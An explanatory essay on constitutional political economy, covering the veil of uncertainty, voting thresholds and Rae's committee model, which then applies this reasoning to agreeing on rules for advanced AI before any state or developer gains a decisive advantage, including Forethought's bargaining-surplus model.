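# Constitutional choice under a veil of uncertainty

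## Choosing rules before knowing one's position

Constitutional choice is the choice of the rules under which people will make later decisions. Economists and philosophers have studied it since the mid-twentieth century, mostly for governments, and some writers now apply the same reasoning to advanced artificial intelligence. This reasoning starts from the idea that people who cannot foresee whom a rule will favour have a selfish reason to want one that treats everybody tolerably.

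Two people who have to share a cake agree that one will cut it and the other will choose the first piece. Their agreement is a constitutional choice. Where to cut and which piece to take are in-period choices, meaning ordinary decisions made under rules that are already fixed. The cutter expects the other person to take the larger piece, so he does best by cutting evenly, and nobody has to be generous. If they settle on the rule before either knows who will cut, they have little to disagree about. But someone who already has the knife and the cake and has begun to eat needs some other reason to accept the rule.

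### The basic terms

In *The Calculus of Consent*, which founded much of this field, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) used "constitution" broadly, for any set of rules that people agree on in advance and then act within. They gave their own preface as an example. Each expected that he would later be tempted to claim credit for the good parts and blame his partner for the mistakes, so they wrote down who had contributed what before going on to other work. Van den Hauwe (1999), in *Public Choice, Constitutional Political Economy and Law and Economics*, described the same division as one between choosing constraints and choosing within them. Other authors use "operational" or "sub-constitutional" for what this account calls "in-period" choice.

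Unanimity requires everyone in a group to agree, so any one member can block a decision. A group needs a rule for choosing its rules, then another for choosing that rule, and so on without end. In their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock set this regress aside by assuming that constitutional decisions require unanimity. They did not recommend unanimity for everyday decisions, where the burden of bargaining can outweigh the protection that a veto gives each member.

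A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, such as a swap between two people who each prefer the other's fruit. People who judge their own interests will veto any change they expect to harm them, so a change that passes unanimously is a Pareto improvement as far as the parties can tell at the time.

The timing of an agreement matters because of risk aversion, the preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average payoff. A risk-averse person would rather have half a cake than toss a coin for the whole of it. For two such people, agreeing before the toss to split the cake whoever wins is a Pareto improvement in prospect, since both prefer it to gambling. After the toss, the winner would be giving up half a cake and getting nothing in return. Even before the toss, a player who knows that the coin is loaded in his favour will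 hold out for more than half, and one who is certain of winning has no reason to agree.

### Two veils

Not knowing one's position can mean two quite different things, and the literature has a "veil" for each.

The veil of uncertainty describes the situation of real people who know who they are but cannot predict how a rule will affect them. A shopkeeper voting on how her town will make planning decisions for the next thirty years knows her trade, income and opinions, but not whether she will more often want to build or object to a neighbour's plans. Buchanan and Tullock supposed that someone in her place will expect to be sometimes on the winning side and sometimes on the losing one, and will therefore want a rule that serves her across both positions. She can choose such a rule out of self-interest, without being impartial, provided that she really cannot predict which position she will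 be in.

Buchanan illustrated the point with a card game in *Rawls on Justice as Fairness* (1972), a review of work by the philosopher John Rawls. Several people discuss the rules before anyone has seen a card. They would all consider it unfair to give every later round to the winner of the first, but they would accept a rule that keeps the rounds independent. The players may still argue about how a rule would work in practice, but self-interest does not prevent them from settling that question.

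The veil of ignorance, by contrast, is imaginary. The economist John Harsanyi and Rawls used it to ask what people would choose if they did not know who they were or would be. Rawls called the setting the original position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that the parties act as trustees for real individuals but lack morally irrelevant facts about them, such as age, sex and religious belief. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* adds the society they come from, their social and economic status in it, and their conceptions of the good. Each omission removes a bias, because a person who knew his status would tend to favour principles that protected it. Harsanyi's chooser knows that he has an equal chance of occupying every position, while Rawls's does not know the probabilities. The two men reached different conclusions about what such choosers would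 pick.

There is some dispute about how much the veil of uncertainty differs from the veil of ignorance. An essay from Liberty Fund (2013) treats uncertainty about the future as functionally similar to a veil of ignorance, because a rule chosen now will govern an indefinite number of situations in which a person will occupy many different roles. It also rightly warns that the two are not interchangeable.

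Rawls's and Buchanan's arguments are open to different objections. Rawls's does not require anybody to be ignorant of his own identity, so it cannot fail because real people know too much. Buchanan's argument from uncertainty is a claim about particular people at a particular date, and it can be false of them. Bet On It's *Magna Carta Club*, a post on an economics blog, allows that a veil may cover some constitutional rules but claims that most of them permanently lock in advantages that somebody already has. That is an objection to Buchanan's argument but not to Rawls's.

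The other reason is that people who accept a rule under real uncertainty have actually agreed to it, and others can hold them to their word. An agreement that imaginary parties would have reached is at most evidence that a rule is fair.

Real veils also vary in thickness, which increases as people become less able to predict their future positions under a rule. The veil tends to be thicker for rules that are more general and last longer. If people could predict nothing about their positions, the two veils would have the same effect on their choice. Buchanan suggested in his review that institutions can deliberately add to the uncertainty, for instance by having a rule take effect some time after its adoption.

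Egypt in 2011 is a real case of an unusually thick veil. The political scientist Nathan J. Brown, quoted in The Dish (2011), wrote that Egyptians seemed to be living in a Rawlsian environment in February and March of that year. Some general tendencies were visible, but nobody knew who the main political actors would be, what they would stand for or how many votes they would win, so people arguing over constitutional design could put principle above party. This was a veil of uncertainty rather than Rawls's hypothetical veil of ignorance, because Egyptians knew their own faith, class and politics.

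### Where the idea came from

The oldest strand is unanimity. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, writing on public finance, argued that reformers should try to change the rules under which politicians decide instead of trying to influence the politicians. As Van den Hauwe recounts, Wicksell used near-unanimous consent to test whether a change in the rules was worth making. He also suggested that public projects that could not win even a majority under the usual methods of finance might quickly pass under near-unanimity. His argument involves no veil, since taxpayers can know what a project will cost them and what it will bring.

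The idea of choosing without knowing one's position came from welfare economics. In 1945 William Vickrey imagined a person choosing which of several economies to join, with an equal chance of becoming any member. Harsanyi based an account of moral judgement on the same idea in papers of 1953 and 1955. In his account, a person's preference between social arrangements is impartial if he forms it as though he were equally likely to end up in anybody's place.

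Buchanan and Tullock joined the two strands. They wrote most of their book in the academic year 1959–60, and in its preface they gave Tullock the main credit for the central model of the chapter on constitutions. They thanked the economist Rutledge Vining for the comparison with the rules of a game. Their own contribution was to replace imagined ignorance with the ordinary difficulty of predicting the future. They argued that because of this difficulty, people might agree unanimously on rules even when they cannot do so on particular policies.

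Rawls published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971, and the Agoraphilia blog post *Did Buchanan & Tullock Scoop Rawls?* (2005) raised the question of who came first. The dates do not clearly show whether Buchanan or Rawls did, though Harsanyi preceded both. *“A Quite Similar Enterprise … Interpreted Quite Differently”?* (Jackson and Stemplowska, 2021) cites a 1958 essay in which Rawls already described a person designing a practice as if an enemy were going to assign him his place in it. Buchanan and Rawls had both learned from the Chicago economist Frank Knight, and they were exchanging letters by the summer of 1962. According to Alejandra Salinas, Buchanan maintained that he had worked in parallel with Rawls and independently of him. She also notes that Rawls cited Buchanan in 1971.

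By 1972 Buchanan had become less sympathetic to Rawls. In his review, he compared two single-round games, one that splits the winnings 60 to 40 and another that splits them 80 to 20. Buchanan thought both games were fair if each player had the same chance of winning, and that Rawls was wrong to look for one best set of principles. If he was right, a veil can rule out some bad rules and still leave a wide choice among the rest.

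The phrase "veil of uncertainty" came later than the argument it describes. The word "veil" does not appear in the 1962 text of *The Calculus of Consent*. Buchanan's 1972 review comes close, with "veil of ignorance" in quotation marks followed by "or uncertainty". He used the full phrase in a 1985 book with Geoffrey Brennan and traced the idea back to *The Calculus of Consent*, though the phrase may have appeared in print between 1972 and 1985. An index that the publisher added to the 1999 reprint of *The Calculus of Consent* lists the relevant pages under "veil of uncertainty".

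### The dispute about AI

Four more terms come from the debate on AI. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains the most capable AI models of its day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An intelligence explosion would be a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, and lock-in is a situation that becomes very hard to reverse. People who use these terms disagree widely about how likely such possibilities are. They matter for constitutional choice because, in terms of Buchanan's card game, a decisive strategic advantage followed by lock-in would mean that the winner of the first round wins all the others.

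People disagree about whether to settle the basic rules on advanced AI before anyone knows who will control it. Those who favour early agreement hold that the rules must be settled by then, because afterwards the winner will have no reason to accept limits. Those who favour waiting reply that rules written now would rest on guesses about an unfamiliar technology, and that binding choices should come when more is known. Sceptics of both hold that the powerful will make the rules to suit themselves, whatever anyone knows at the time.

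Much of the disagreement depends on questions of fact. One is whether people choose fairer rules when they cannot see their own position. The case for early agreement assumes that they do, but Voigt (2015) surveyed theoretical, experimental and empirical work in *Veilonomics* and found the central conjectures about veils unsatisfactory. Another is whether rules that people agreed on under uncertainty have lasted once it became clear who gained from them. If most of them collapsed, the historical record supports the sceptics.

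Parties can agree on rules for advanced AI more easily when they don't know who will lead, but if they also don't know what the technology will do, it is harder to write a rule worth agreeing on.

It is unclear whether early commitments would bind the eventual leader. Van den Hauwe recalls Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens and had his crew, whose ears were plugged, tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards them. A society has no such outside device, because the people who enforce its rules can also break them when they would benefit. It therefore needs self-enforcing rules, which each party keeps because breaking them would leave that party worse off. Such rules are hardest to write for a developer or government with a decisive strategic advantage.

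## Buchanan and Tullock's argument for agreeing on rules under uncertainty

In the central model of *The Calculus of Consent*, one person must decide how many members of his group have to agree before the group can act. He could require the agreement of one member, a majority or everybody. Buchanan and Tullock treated the choice as a trade-off between two kinds of cost. They worked out what one person would choose, and then asked why everybody else might choose the same.

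### The two costs

External costs are the losses a person expects from decisions that others take against his interest. Economists usually apply the term to private conduct, such as a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing, but Buchanan and Tullock also applied it to acts of government in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. Someone who unwillingly pays tax for a service to other people suffers the same kind of loss as the factory's neighbours. His loss may well be larger, because property law limits what neighbours can do to each other but protects people less clearly against the state.

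These costs are highest if any one member can order action on behalf of the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock imagined a town that repairs a street whenever a resident asks and raises its property tax to cover the bill. Suppose the town has a hundred households and each repair costs $1,000. The household that asks for a repair pays only $10, so it will ask even if the repair is worth $11 to it. If all hundred households do this, each pays $1,000 in tax and gets a repair worth $11 to it.

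Fewer such requests go through if two residents have to agree, and fewer still if three do. A person's expected external costs keep falling as the required number rises. They reach zero at unanimity, because he will veto anything he expects to harm him.

Decision-making costs are the time, effort and bargaining that agreement takes. By contrast, they rise as more people must agree, slowly at first and then very steeply as the rule approaches unanimity. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, the book's eighth chapter, explains this by whether the others can replace a stubborn member. Under majority rule, a member who asks too much for his vote loses his place in the majority to somebody who asks less. Under unanimity nobody can be replaced, so each member can try to take the whole gain from agreement. It is therefore harder to win over all 51 members of a committee than any 51 members of a committee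 of 100. Some American towns let 20 per cent of the property owners in an area block an exception to the local land-use rules. An applicant then needs the consent of four-fifths of his neighbours, which is much easier to get than everyone's.

The person choosing a rule picks the number of people who must agree, *k*, that minimises *C*(*k*) + *D*(*k*), where *C*(*k*) is his expected external costs and *D*(*k*) his expected decision-making costs. Below that number, requiring one more person's consent reduces his expected external costs by more than it raises his expected decision-making costs, and above it the reverse is true. This calculation does not in itself favour a simple majority, which would be a natural choice only if one of the cost curves bent sharply at the halfway point. Buchanan and Tullock thought that anyone who believed in such a bend should have to show it.

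### Rights and routine matters

The best number of people to require for agreement depends on the subject of the decision. When a group can change somebody's property or other basic rights, the individual fears severe losses, and his external costs stay high until almost everyone must agree. He will accept a great deal of bargaining to get something close to a veto. If he cannot have that, he may prefer to leave the matter in private hands and live with whatever harm his neighbours do him. Buchanan and Tullock's example is a change in the permitted use of a piece of land, for which a town may require near-consensus among the nearby owners.

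Most of what governments do is less threatening. Left to themselves, people may school their children too little, neglect fire hazards or let mosquitoes breed on their land, so a person has reason to want collective action on all of these. An adverse vote will hurt him, but usually less than years of haggling would, so he accepts a lower voting threshold. If the threshold is too low, he expects so many bad decisions that he would rather have no collective action, and if it is too high, bargaining uses up the gain from acting together. He therefore cannot say whether the group should take over an activity until he knows which voting rule it will use. He also wants different voting rules for different kinds of decision, which is what Buchanan and Tullock meant when they concluded that it is rational to have a constitution.

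Buchanan and Tullock also pointed out a substitute for a high voting threshold. If laws have to treat everyone alike, or if the people who use a service pay for it, a majority has fewer ways to enrich itself at a minority's expense. External costs are then lower under every voting rule, so a cautious person can accept a lower threshold.

### Why accept a rule that will sometimes defeat you?

Buchanan and Tullock began the next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, by supposing that bargaining takes no time or effort. A rational person would then want every collective decision to require unanimity. Their example was several owners drilling into one pool of oil, each draining it at the others' expense. An owner with newer equipment than the rest wants a collective limit on drilling, but a majority may set quotas that suit the older rigs, so only a veto protects him fully.

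A veto need not prevent useful changes, because those who gain can pay those who would lose. For example, householders can pay a factory to install equipment that cuts its smoke. Buchanan and Tullock said that if no payment would satisfy both sides, even with costless bargaining, the external cost was only apparent. This conclusion is hard on householders with little money, because what they can offer depends on what they own.

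In practice bargaining takes a lot of time and effort, so people have a reason to accept less than unanimity. Each person compares what he gains when he is in the winning group with what he loses when he is in the losing one. He does not have to weigh his welfare against anyone else's, a comparison that many economists refuse to make.

Suppose, using invented figures, that majority rule would pass 100 proposals over twenty years, and that a voter expects to like 60 of them and dislike 40. Each one he likes is worth 10 to him and each one he dislikes leaves him 8 worse off, so he gains 280 overall. Under unanimity, only 20 proposals would pass after bargaining, and each is worth 10 to him minus 3 for the effort of reaching agreement, for a total of 140. He therefore prefers majority rule, even though he expects to dislike 40 of the proposals it passes. If every other voter expects a similar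 record, they will all agree to adopt majority rule, even though it doesn't require unanimity for later decisions.

Uncertainty leads the voters to expect to like similar numbers of proposals. A purely selfish person and a purely altruistic one might then vote for the same rule. But a voter who expects to dislike 80 of the 100 proposals will expect a net loss of 440 under majority rule and insist on a veto, while one who expects to like 80 will expect a net gain of 640 and see no need for a veto. Buchanan and Tullock claimed only that a less-than-unanimous rule "may" win everybody's consent, and explained in a footnote that sharp differences in people's preferences could prevent it.

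### Partisan rules and permanent coalitions

In the second half of *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock set out the conditions under which someone would gain by pressing for a rule that favours his own side. He must be able to foresee which issues will arise and how at least one of them would turn out under the generally best rule. He must dislike that outcome and know of another rule that would give him a better one. His gain on that issue must outweigh his losses on all the others, including those he did not foresee. And everybody else must accept the rule he proposes.

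Buchanan and Tullock admitted that all but the last two of these conditions often hold. They relied on the fact that it is hard to know whether a partisan rule will benefit you across every future issue, and that everyone else can veto it. But a person who cares about one issue far more than all the rest does not need to foresee the rest. And someone who knows that a fair rule will hurt him cannot impose his own rule, but he can veto the fair one, which leaves the group as it is.

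Buchanan and Tullock described the most important limit as the need for the people choosing rules to meet as equals, meaning that they accept their differences without rancour and see no predictable basis for permanent coalitions. Members of a group that already holds power and knows it is dominant have no economic reason to give others an equal part in government. They might do so for other reasons, but the people below them would seldom believe it. The theory therefore has little relevance to a society deeply divided by class, race or religion if one side already has a clear advantage when the rules are chosen. By the same reasoning, a state or company confident of controlling advanced AI would have no economic reason to accept limits on whoever controls it.

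Buchanan and Tullock played down this problem. They argued that coalitions will tend to be temporary as long as people can move between groups, and that the theory fails completely only among people who do not really form a "society". The first point is reasonable, and it makes the amount of mobility between groups the main thing to examine in any particular case. The second is nearly true by definition.

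### Rae's committee

The political scientist Douglas Rae observed that Buchanan and Tullock had not rigorously evaluated different voting rules, and he doubted whether their two costs could be added on one scale. In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, Rae (1969) left bargaining out and counted how often a rule would go against a member of a committee. In his model, members decide independently and vote sincerely. Each is as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it, and cares equally about every issue. A rule can fail a member by blocking a change he wants or by imposing one he does not.

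For any one member of a committee of five, the other four can line up for and against a proposal in 16 equally likely ways. None of the four favours it in 1 of these ways, one does in 4, two do in 6, three do in 4, and all four do in 1. If three votes are needed and the member favours the proposal, it fails when at most one of the others joins him, which happens in 5 of the 16 cases. If he opposes it, it passes when at least three of the others favour it, which also happens in 5 of the 16. So the result goes against him in 5 cases out of 16, or 31%, and he gets his way in the other 11, the figure that Rae gives. The same count for every possible threshold, taken over all 32 combinations of his vote and the others', is as follows.

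| Votes needed | Blocks a change he wants | Imposes a change he opposes | Goes against him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 32 | 15 of 32 | 47% |
| 2 | 1 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 5 of 32 | 5 of 32 | 31% |
| 4 | 11 of 32 | 1 of 32 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 15 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 47% |

Rae's own formulae leave out the case in which nobody favours the proposal. This omission raises each percentage by a point or two but does not change the ranking.

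A member who minds both kinds of failure equally does best under majority rule, which Buchanan and Tullock had declined to treat as special. Suppose instead that an unwanted change hurts him *c* times as much as a blocked one. His expected loss is then proportional to 5 + 5*c* when three must agree, 11 + *c* when four must, and 15 under unanimity. Requiring four votes is better for him than requiring three once *c* is above 1.5, and unanimity is better still once *c* is above 4. Rae remarked that a conservative would probably give unwanted change more weight. So would anyone whose rights were at stake, since losing one's house to a new road is far worse than not getting the road. The count therefore supports a high threshold for rights and a low one for routine matters, even if bargaining has no costs.

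The two models disagree about unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock would consider it ideal if bargaining were free, whereas in Rae's committee it goes against a member nearly half the time even though nobody bargains. They differ because Rae's members can only vote yes or no, while in the *Calculus* the supporters of a blocked proposal can offer to pay its opponents if it benefits the supporters more than it harms the opponents. Unanimity therefore works better when people can pay each other, which in much of politics they cannot do or find awkward to try. *Constitutional Uncertainties* defends Buchanan and Tullock against the criticisms that their starting point, an economy that government leaves alone, lacks justification and that it presupposes a requirement of unanimity for any change. It finds their attack on simple majorities less convincing, as well as their attempt to show that higher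 thresholds do not give minorities too much power. It also holds that such thresholds should sometimes protect minorities.

Rae also noted that three of the five committee members could form a permanent coalition, settling every issue by a vote among themselves and then voting as a bloc. Each of the three would get his way in 12 cases out of 16 instead of 11. The two outsiders would get theirs only half the time, as often as if the committee tossed a coin. Averaged over all five members, the success rate falls from 69% to 65%. All five would therefore gain from a rule against blocs before anyone knows who will be in the bloc, but only the outsiders would gain from it once the bloc has formed.

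### General and lasting rules

In *The Reason of Rules*, Brennan and Buchanan (1985) gave two reasons why it is hard for people to predict their position under a rule. The first is that rules are general. A dairy farmer knows that a cut in the support price of milk will make him poorer, and he will fight it. He is much less sure how he would fare if the government stopped interfering with prices altogether, because he would lose as a seller of milk but might gain as a buyer of nearly everything else. The second is that rules are permanent. A balanced-budget rule applies to many future budgets, and a voter cannot tell what he will want from most of them.

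General rules also make bargaining easier. Someone who holds out over a rule that will apply equally to everyone has less to gain than a trader who holds out for a better price, because he cannot win terms for himself alone, as the trader can. This partly offsets the great time and effort that Buchanan and Tullock had expected bargaining to take when nearly everyone must agree.

Brennan and Buchanan also argued that people under a thick veil, who do not know how a rule will affect them, look first for arrangements that rule out disaster. Suppose a lottery picked one citizen, who could then imprison anybody for as long as he liked. Everyone would have the same chance of winning, but almost everyone would reject the rule, because the harm from somebody else's arbitrary power far outweighs the chance of having it oneself.

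When people expect a rule to last, they find it easier to agree on a fair one, because they cannot foresee their positions over its lifetime. But whether the rule does last depends on what people do later, when they can see who has gained from it. Brennan and Buchanan argued that expecting a rule to last helps people agree on a fair one. In setting out the veil, they did not claim that a fair rule will last. They described people choosing among rules "guaranteed to be quasi-permanent", and they acknowledged that a government, once sovereign, may not willingly stay within its limits.

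The two claims are connected, though. If people suspect that a rule will be abandoned the first time it hurts somebody powerful, they will judge it by its effects over the next few years, which they can predict fairly well. Even before the rule takes effect, doubts about enforcement therefore make people less uncertain about what it will mean for them.

### Legal devices and their price

Constitutional economists had mostly asked how uncertainty affects the people who write a constitution. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule looked for the same effect in ordinary law, asking in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (2001) how a constitution can impose uncertainty on the officials who later act under it.

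Vermeule doubted that making decisions permanent would create enough uncertainty to restrain self-interest. People care less about the distant future than the near future. Someone who discounts future benefits at 10% a year values a benefit thirty years away at about 6% of its size, so not knowing his position in thirty years will hardly affect his choice. Officials can also write a decision so narrowly that it governs no later case, and their successors can explain away an inconvenient precedent. If today's majority expects that, it has little reason to be moderate. Vermeule added that delegates to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787 heard appeals to this kind of uncertainty and still often pursued their states' short-term interests.

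Other devices depend less on concern for the distant future. For example, a legislature can be required to make general rules that apply only to later conduct. Vermeule compared three imaginary statutes that punish theft with death. The first covers everyone who steals from now on. The second covers everyone who has stolen in the past, and legislators can pass it safely if they know that they and their friends have stolen nothing. The third covers only future thefts by anyone named Vermeule, so legislators with other surnames are safe. Only the first puts legislators at any risk that the law will one day catch them or their allies. Ruling out the other two therefore takes both a ban on retroactive punishment and a ban on singling people out.

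Delay is another device, and Vermeule's example is the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, which James Madison introduced in the First Congress and the states finished ratifying only in 1992. Under the amendment, a law changing the pay of members of Congress cannot take effect until after the next election of the House of Representatives. Vermeule argued that the delay matters because members cannot collect an increase in the meantime and, when they vote, do not know whether they will still be in office to collect it later. Voters could punish a greedy Congress even without the delay, since Congress has to publish its spending.

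The amendment also shows how thin such a veil can be. A representative with a safe seat can be fairly confident of receiving a raise that Congress approves. Most senators can be almost certain of receiving it, because they serve six-year terms and about two-thirds of them are not up for election in any given House election. A longer delay would increase the uncertainty, but Congress would then have to guess what salaries ought to be many years ahead.

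That guess is an example of the first drawback Vermeule named, lost information. A device that hides who will gain from a decision may also hide facts that officials need to decide well. The other drawback is lost motivation, since people who have nothing to gain from a decision may not bother to make one. Vermeule used this to explain why the US Constitution places more such devices on Congress than on the president or the courts. Its framers feared that Congress would do too much and the president too little, so they could accept a sluggish legislature more easily than a sluggish executive. He offered this as an interpretation of the document, not a historical finding. He also admitted that the point about information, taken alone, could account for almost any pattern of rules, since one can always suppose that the missing facts were valuable in one place and not in another.

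### Who chose the rule for choosing rules?

Buchanan and Tullock raised the objection that a rule for choosing rules must itself be chosen by some further rule, and so on without end. They stopped this regress by assuming unanimity at the highest level. If they had stopped at a two-thirds majority instead, the outvoted third could ask what gave the majority the right to impose that rule, an objection no one has when everyone has agreed.

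But unanimity favors the status quo, because anyone who does well out of the existing arrangement can block a new one or demand large concessions for agreeing to it. In his foreword to the 1999 edition, Robert Tollison recalls that some early reviewers called the approach conservative for this reason. He replied that the book had led to much work on alternatives to ordinary majority voting. That shows its influence was not conservative, but a veto still gives an advantage to people who are already well placed. This advantage is smallest when a group makes rules for something new, before anyone has a settled position to defend.

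### Consent that nobody gave

The economists Walter Block and Thomas DiLorenzo attacked the idea of consent itself from a libertarian position. In *Constitutional Economics and The Calculus of Consent* (2001), they objected that people can only consent to a contract if they already have rights, yet Buchanan and Tullock wanted the constitution to define those rights. Buchanan and Tullock admitted in the *Calculus* to "jumping over" the first definition of rights. Block and DiLorenzo also thought that "voluntary government" was a contradiction. In their view, a fire brigade that every villager agrees to pay for is a private club, and if one villager refuses and has to pay anyway, the others are coercing him.

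*The Reason of Rules* contains a reply to the complaint about rights. Brennan and Buchanan described the first agreement as an exchange in which each person gives up the freedom to plunder the others and gets security in return. On this account, people create rights by agreeing and don't need to have them beforehand. But a strong person gives up more plunder than a weak one and can ask for better terms, a problem Buchanan had already taken up in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975).

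The fire brigade argument is weaker because it overlooks the distinction between choosing a rule and making decisions under it. If all the villagers agree to set the brigade's budget by majority vote, a villager who is later outvoted has still consented to the way the budget was set, though not to the budget itself. This answers Block and DiLorenzo for the original villagers, but not for their grandchildren or for a neighbour who never joined.

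Almost nobody has agreed to the constitution they live under. Brennan and Buchanan granted that most states began with the conquest of the weak by the strong, but thought this irrelevant to their question of whether people could have agreed to the existing rules. In their view, a state that passes this test is legitimate "as if" it had begun with a contract. They argued that anyone who rejects the test but still insists on consent must call almost every state illegitimate.

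This is a fair answer, but it gives up the advantage that real consent has over imagined consent, since an "as if" agreement does not create a promise. The advantage remains where a few identifiable parties actually sign an agreement, as governments do with a treaty, but it covers only those parties and not the other people the treaty affects.

### Self-interest and knowledge

People who seek favours for themselves in ordinary politics might also do so when they write the rules. Niclas Berggren, in The Independent Review (2014), pointed out that Brennan and Buchanan saw this difficulty and appealed to a norm. They wrote in *The Reason of Rules* that people must place some value on the good of the whole community, over and above their own share of it. Berggren found it unclear where such a norm comes from or how it would work. The 1962 argument needed only self-interest and uncertainty. If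 it also needs public spirit, a thick veil makes fair rules easier to reach but does not guarantee them.

Berggren also asked whether people with limited knowledge can be expected to agree on rules, and how much such agreement would justify. He cited Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg, who in 1989 divided a person's preference for a rule into his interest, meaning how he values the results he expects, and his theory of what the rule will do. A veil of uncertainty reduces conflicts of interest, but people behind it may still hold different theories. Buchanan and Tullock expected reasonable discussion to deal with those differences. That is plausible for voting rules, which people have seen used in many countries and committees, but they have much less to discuss when a rule is for something nobody has seen in operation.

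## The case for settling AI rules before anyone has won

Some writers still want to settle the most important rules on advanced AI early, because they expect rivals to accept limits only while each of them might end up the loser.

### A guaranteed share or a chance of everything

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse made this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, which researches how to prepare for advanced AI. They thought that some opportunities, including the chance for rivals to reach agreements, will close before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives. Some people think that only one problem needs work now, that of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. On this view, AI takes over if that fails, and if it succeeds, people can ask a superintelligence to solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse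 agreed that some work can wait, such as searching by hand for new drugs that AI may soon find much faster.

The main example is the United States and China. Each could prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of having all of them. While the outcome is uncertain, each therefore has a reason to promise that if it wins, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has this reason to make the promise.

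MacAskill and Moorhouse applied the same reasoning within a single country. Almost everyone in the US might agree today that no person or tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain great power from AI, those people will do more to keep and extend it, and restrictions on them will come too late. MacAskill and Moorhouse called the current uncertainty about who will gain power a veil of ignorance, though in Buchanan's terms it is a veil of uncertainty.

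The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar point in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of his chapter on collaboration, he thought it best to start collaborating early, while nobody knows who will benefit most, but saw that this is hard because few people yet think the project important. For the time being, he suggested promoting a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Such a principle is easy to support because it leaves open who would have to give up what. Later writers have tried to be more specific.

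### What a deal is worth at different odds

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) uses a simple model to quantify the preference for a guaranteed share. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.) In the model, the US and China each control 10 units of resources today. If they make no deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, and the other will be left with 1. The US wins with probability *p* and China with probability 1 − *p*, and both countries agree on the value of *p*.

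Each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Economists call this logarithmic utility. With base-10 logarithms, 1 unit has a utility of 0, 10 units have a utility of 1, and 10,000 units have a utility of 4, so the race gives the US an expected utility of 4*p*. The US's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount it values as much as the race, is 10^(4*p*) units, and China's is 10^(4(1 − *p*)) units.

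At even odds each certainty equivalent is 10², or 100 units. Each side would rather have 101 units for certain than take its chances, and they have 10,000 to divide. The surplus is what remains after each side has received its certainty equivalent:

surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*))

The surplus is 9,800 at even odds, so almost any division would suit both sides better than racing. If the US has a 90% chance of winning, it will insist on at least 3,981 units, and the surplus falls to 6,016. At 99%, it will insist on at least 9,120 units, about 91% of the total. A deal is still possible, but the surplus is only 879. Each side will accept an even split as long as its own chance of winning is no higher than about 92.5%.

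MacAskill and Moorhouse's example fits these figures easily. The side with a 20% chance of winning values that chance at 6.3 units, but would get 2,000 from a guaranteed fifth. The other side values its 80% chance at 1,585 units, but would get 8,000 from a guaranteed four-fifths.

Forethought also gave reasons for outsiders to want such a deal. A single ruler who controlled everything could impose narrow values on everyone, and nobody could leave. With two independent powers, people could compare systems, and the powers could bargain over moral questions, each giving way on what matters more to the other. An outsider who is unsure which values are right has reason to prefer this to staking the whole future on one set of values.

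### Why delay has a price

Forethought argued that the two sides should make a deal as soon as they can, because the surplus shrinks on average as news arrives. Suppose the odds are even today and tomorrow's news will give one side a 90% chance of winning, but nobody knows which side. The surplus then falls from 9,800 today to 6,016 tomorrow, whichever side the news favours.

News can also bring the odds closer together, but on average the gain from this does not make up for the loss when news pushes them further apart. Suppose the US has an 80% chance now, and that next year's news is equally likely to raise it to 95% or lower it to 65%. The surplus is 8,409 today. It will be 3,689 if the news is good for the US and 9,577 if it is bad, for an average of 6,633. The average falls because the curve of the surplus against *p* is a dome that gets steeper towards both edges, so a move towards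 the edge loses more than an equal move towards the middle gains. The average of next year's possible values of *p* must equal today's value, because if both sides expected *p* to rise, they would already have raised their estimate.

The side that is ahead may still want to wait. In the same example, suppose the two always split the surplus equally. If the US made a deal today, it would get its certainty equivalent of 1,585 plus half of the 8,409 surplus, or 5,789 units. If it waited, it would get either 8,154 or 5,186. It values that gamble at 6,503, so it would turn down 5,789 today. But China values its own prospects next year at only 2,981, so it can offer the US 6,700 units today and keep 3,300, which both sides prefer to waiting. Forethought concluded that at any point before one side has definitely won, the side that is behind can offer the leader good enough terms to make an early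 deal worthwhile for both.

Forethought explains that the leader's better terms come out of the surplus that delay would destroy. This overstates the saving if the two sides would still reach a deal next year. The expected surplus in the example falls by 1,776 units, but most of this is a gain in bargaining power for the US, since the two sides would still have all 10,000 units to share. Dealing now spares them the risk of having to accept worse terms later, and avoiding that risk is worth 516 units to them together. The case for hurrying is much stronger if delay might mean that one side wins outright and there is no deal.

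### When the gain disappears

The size of the surplus depends heavily on how each side values resources. The table keeps Forethought's payoffs but adds two other assumptions. Under square-root utility, a side has to quadruple its resources to double their value, and it is less averse to risk than under logarithmic utility. Under linear utility, every unit is worth the same, so a side is indifferent to risk.

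| How each side values resources | Surplus at even odds | Surplus at 90% | Surplus at 99% | Accepts an even split up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 9,800 | 6,016 | 879 | 92.5% |
| Square root | 4,900 | 1,763 | 193 | 70% |
| Linear | −1 | −1 | −1 | 50% |

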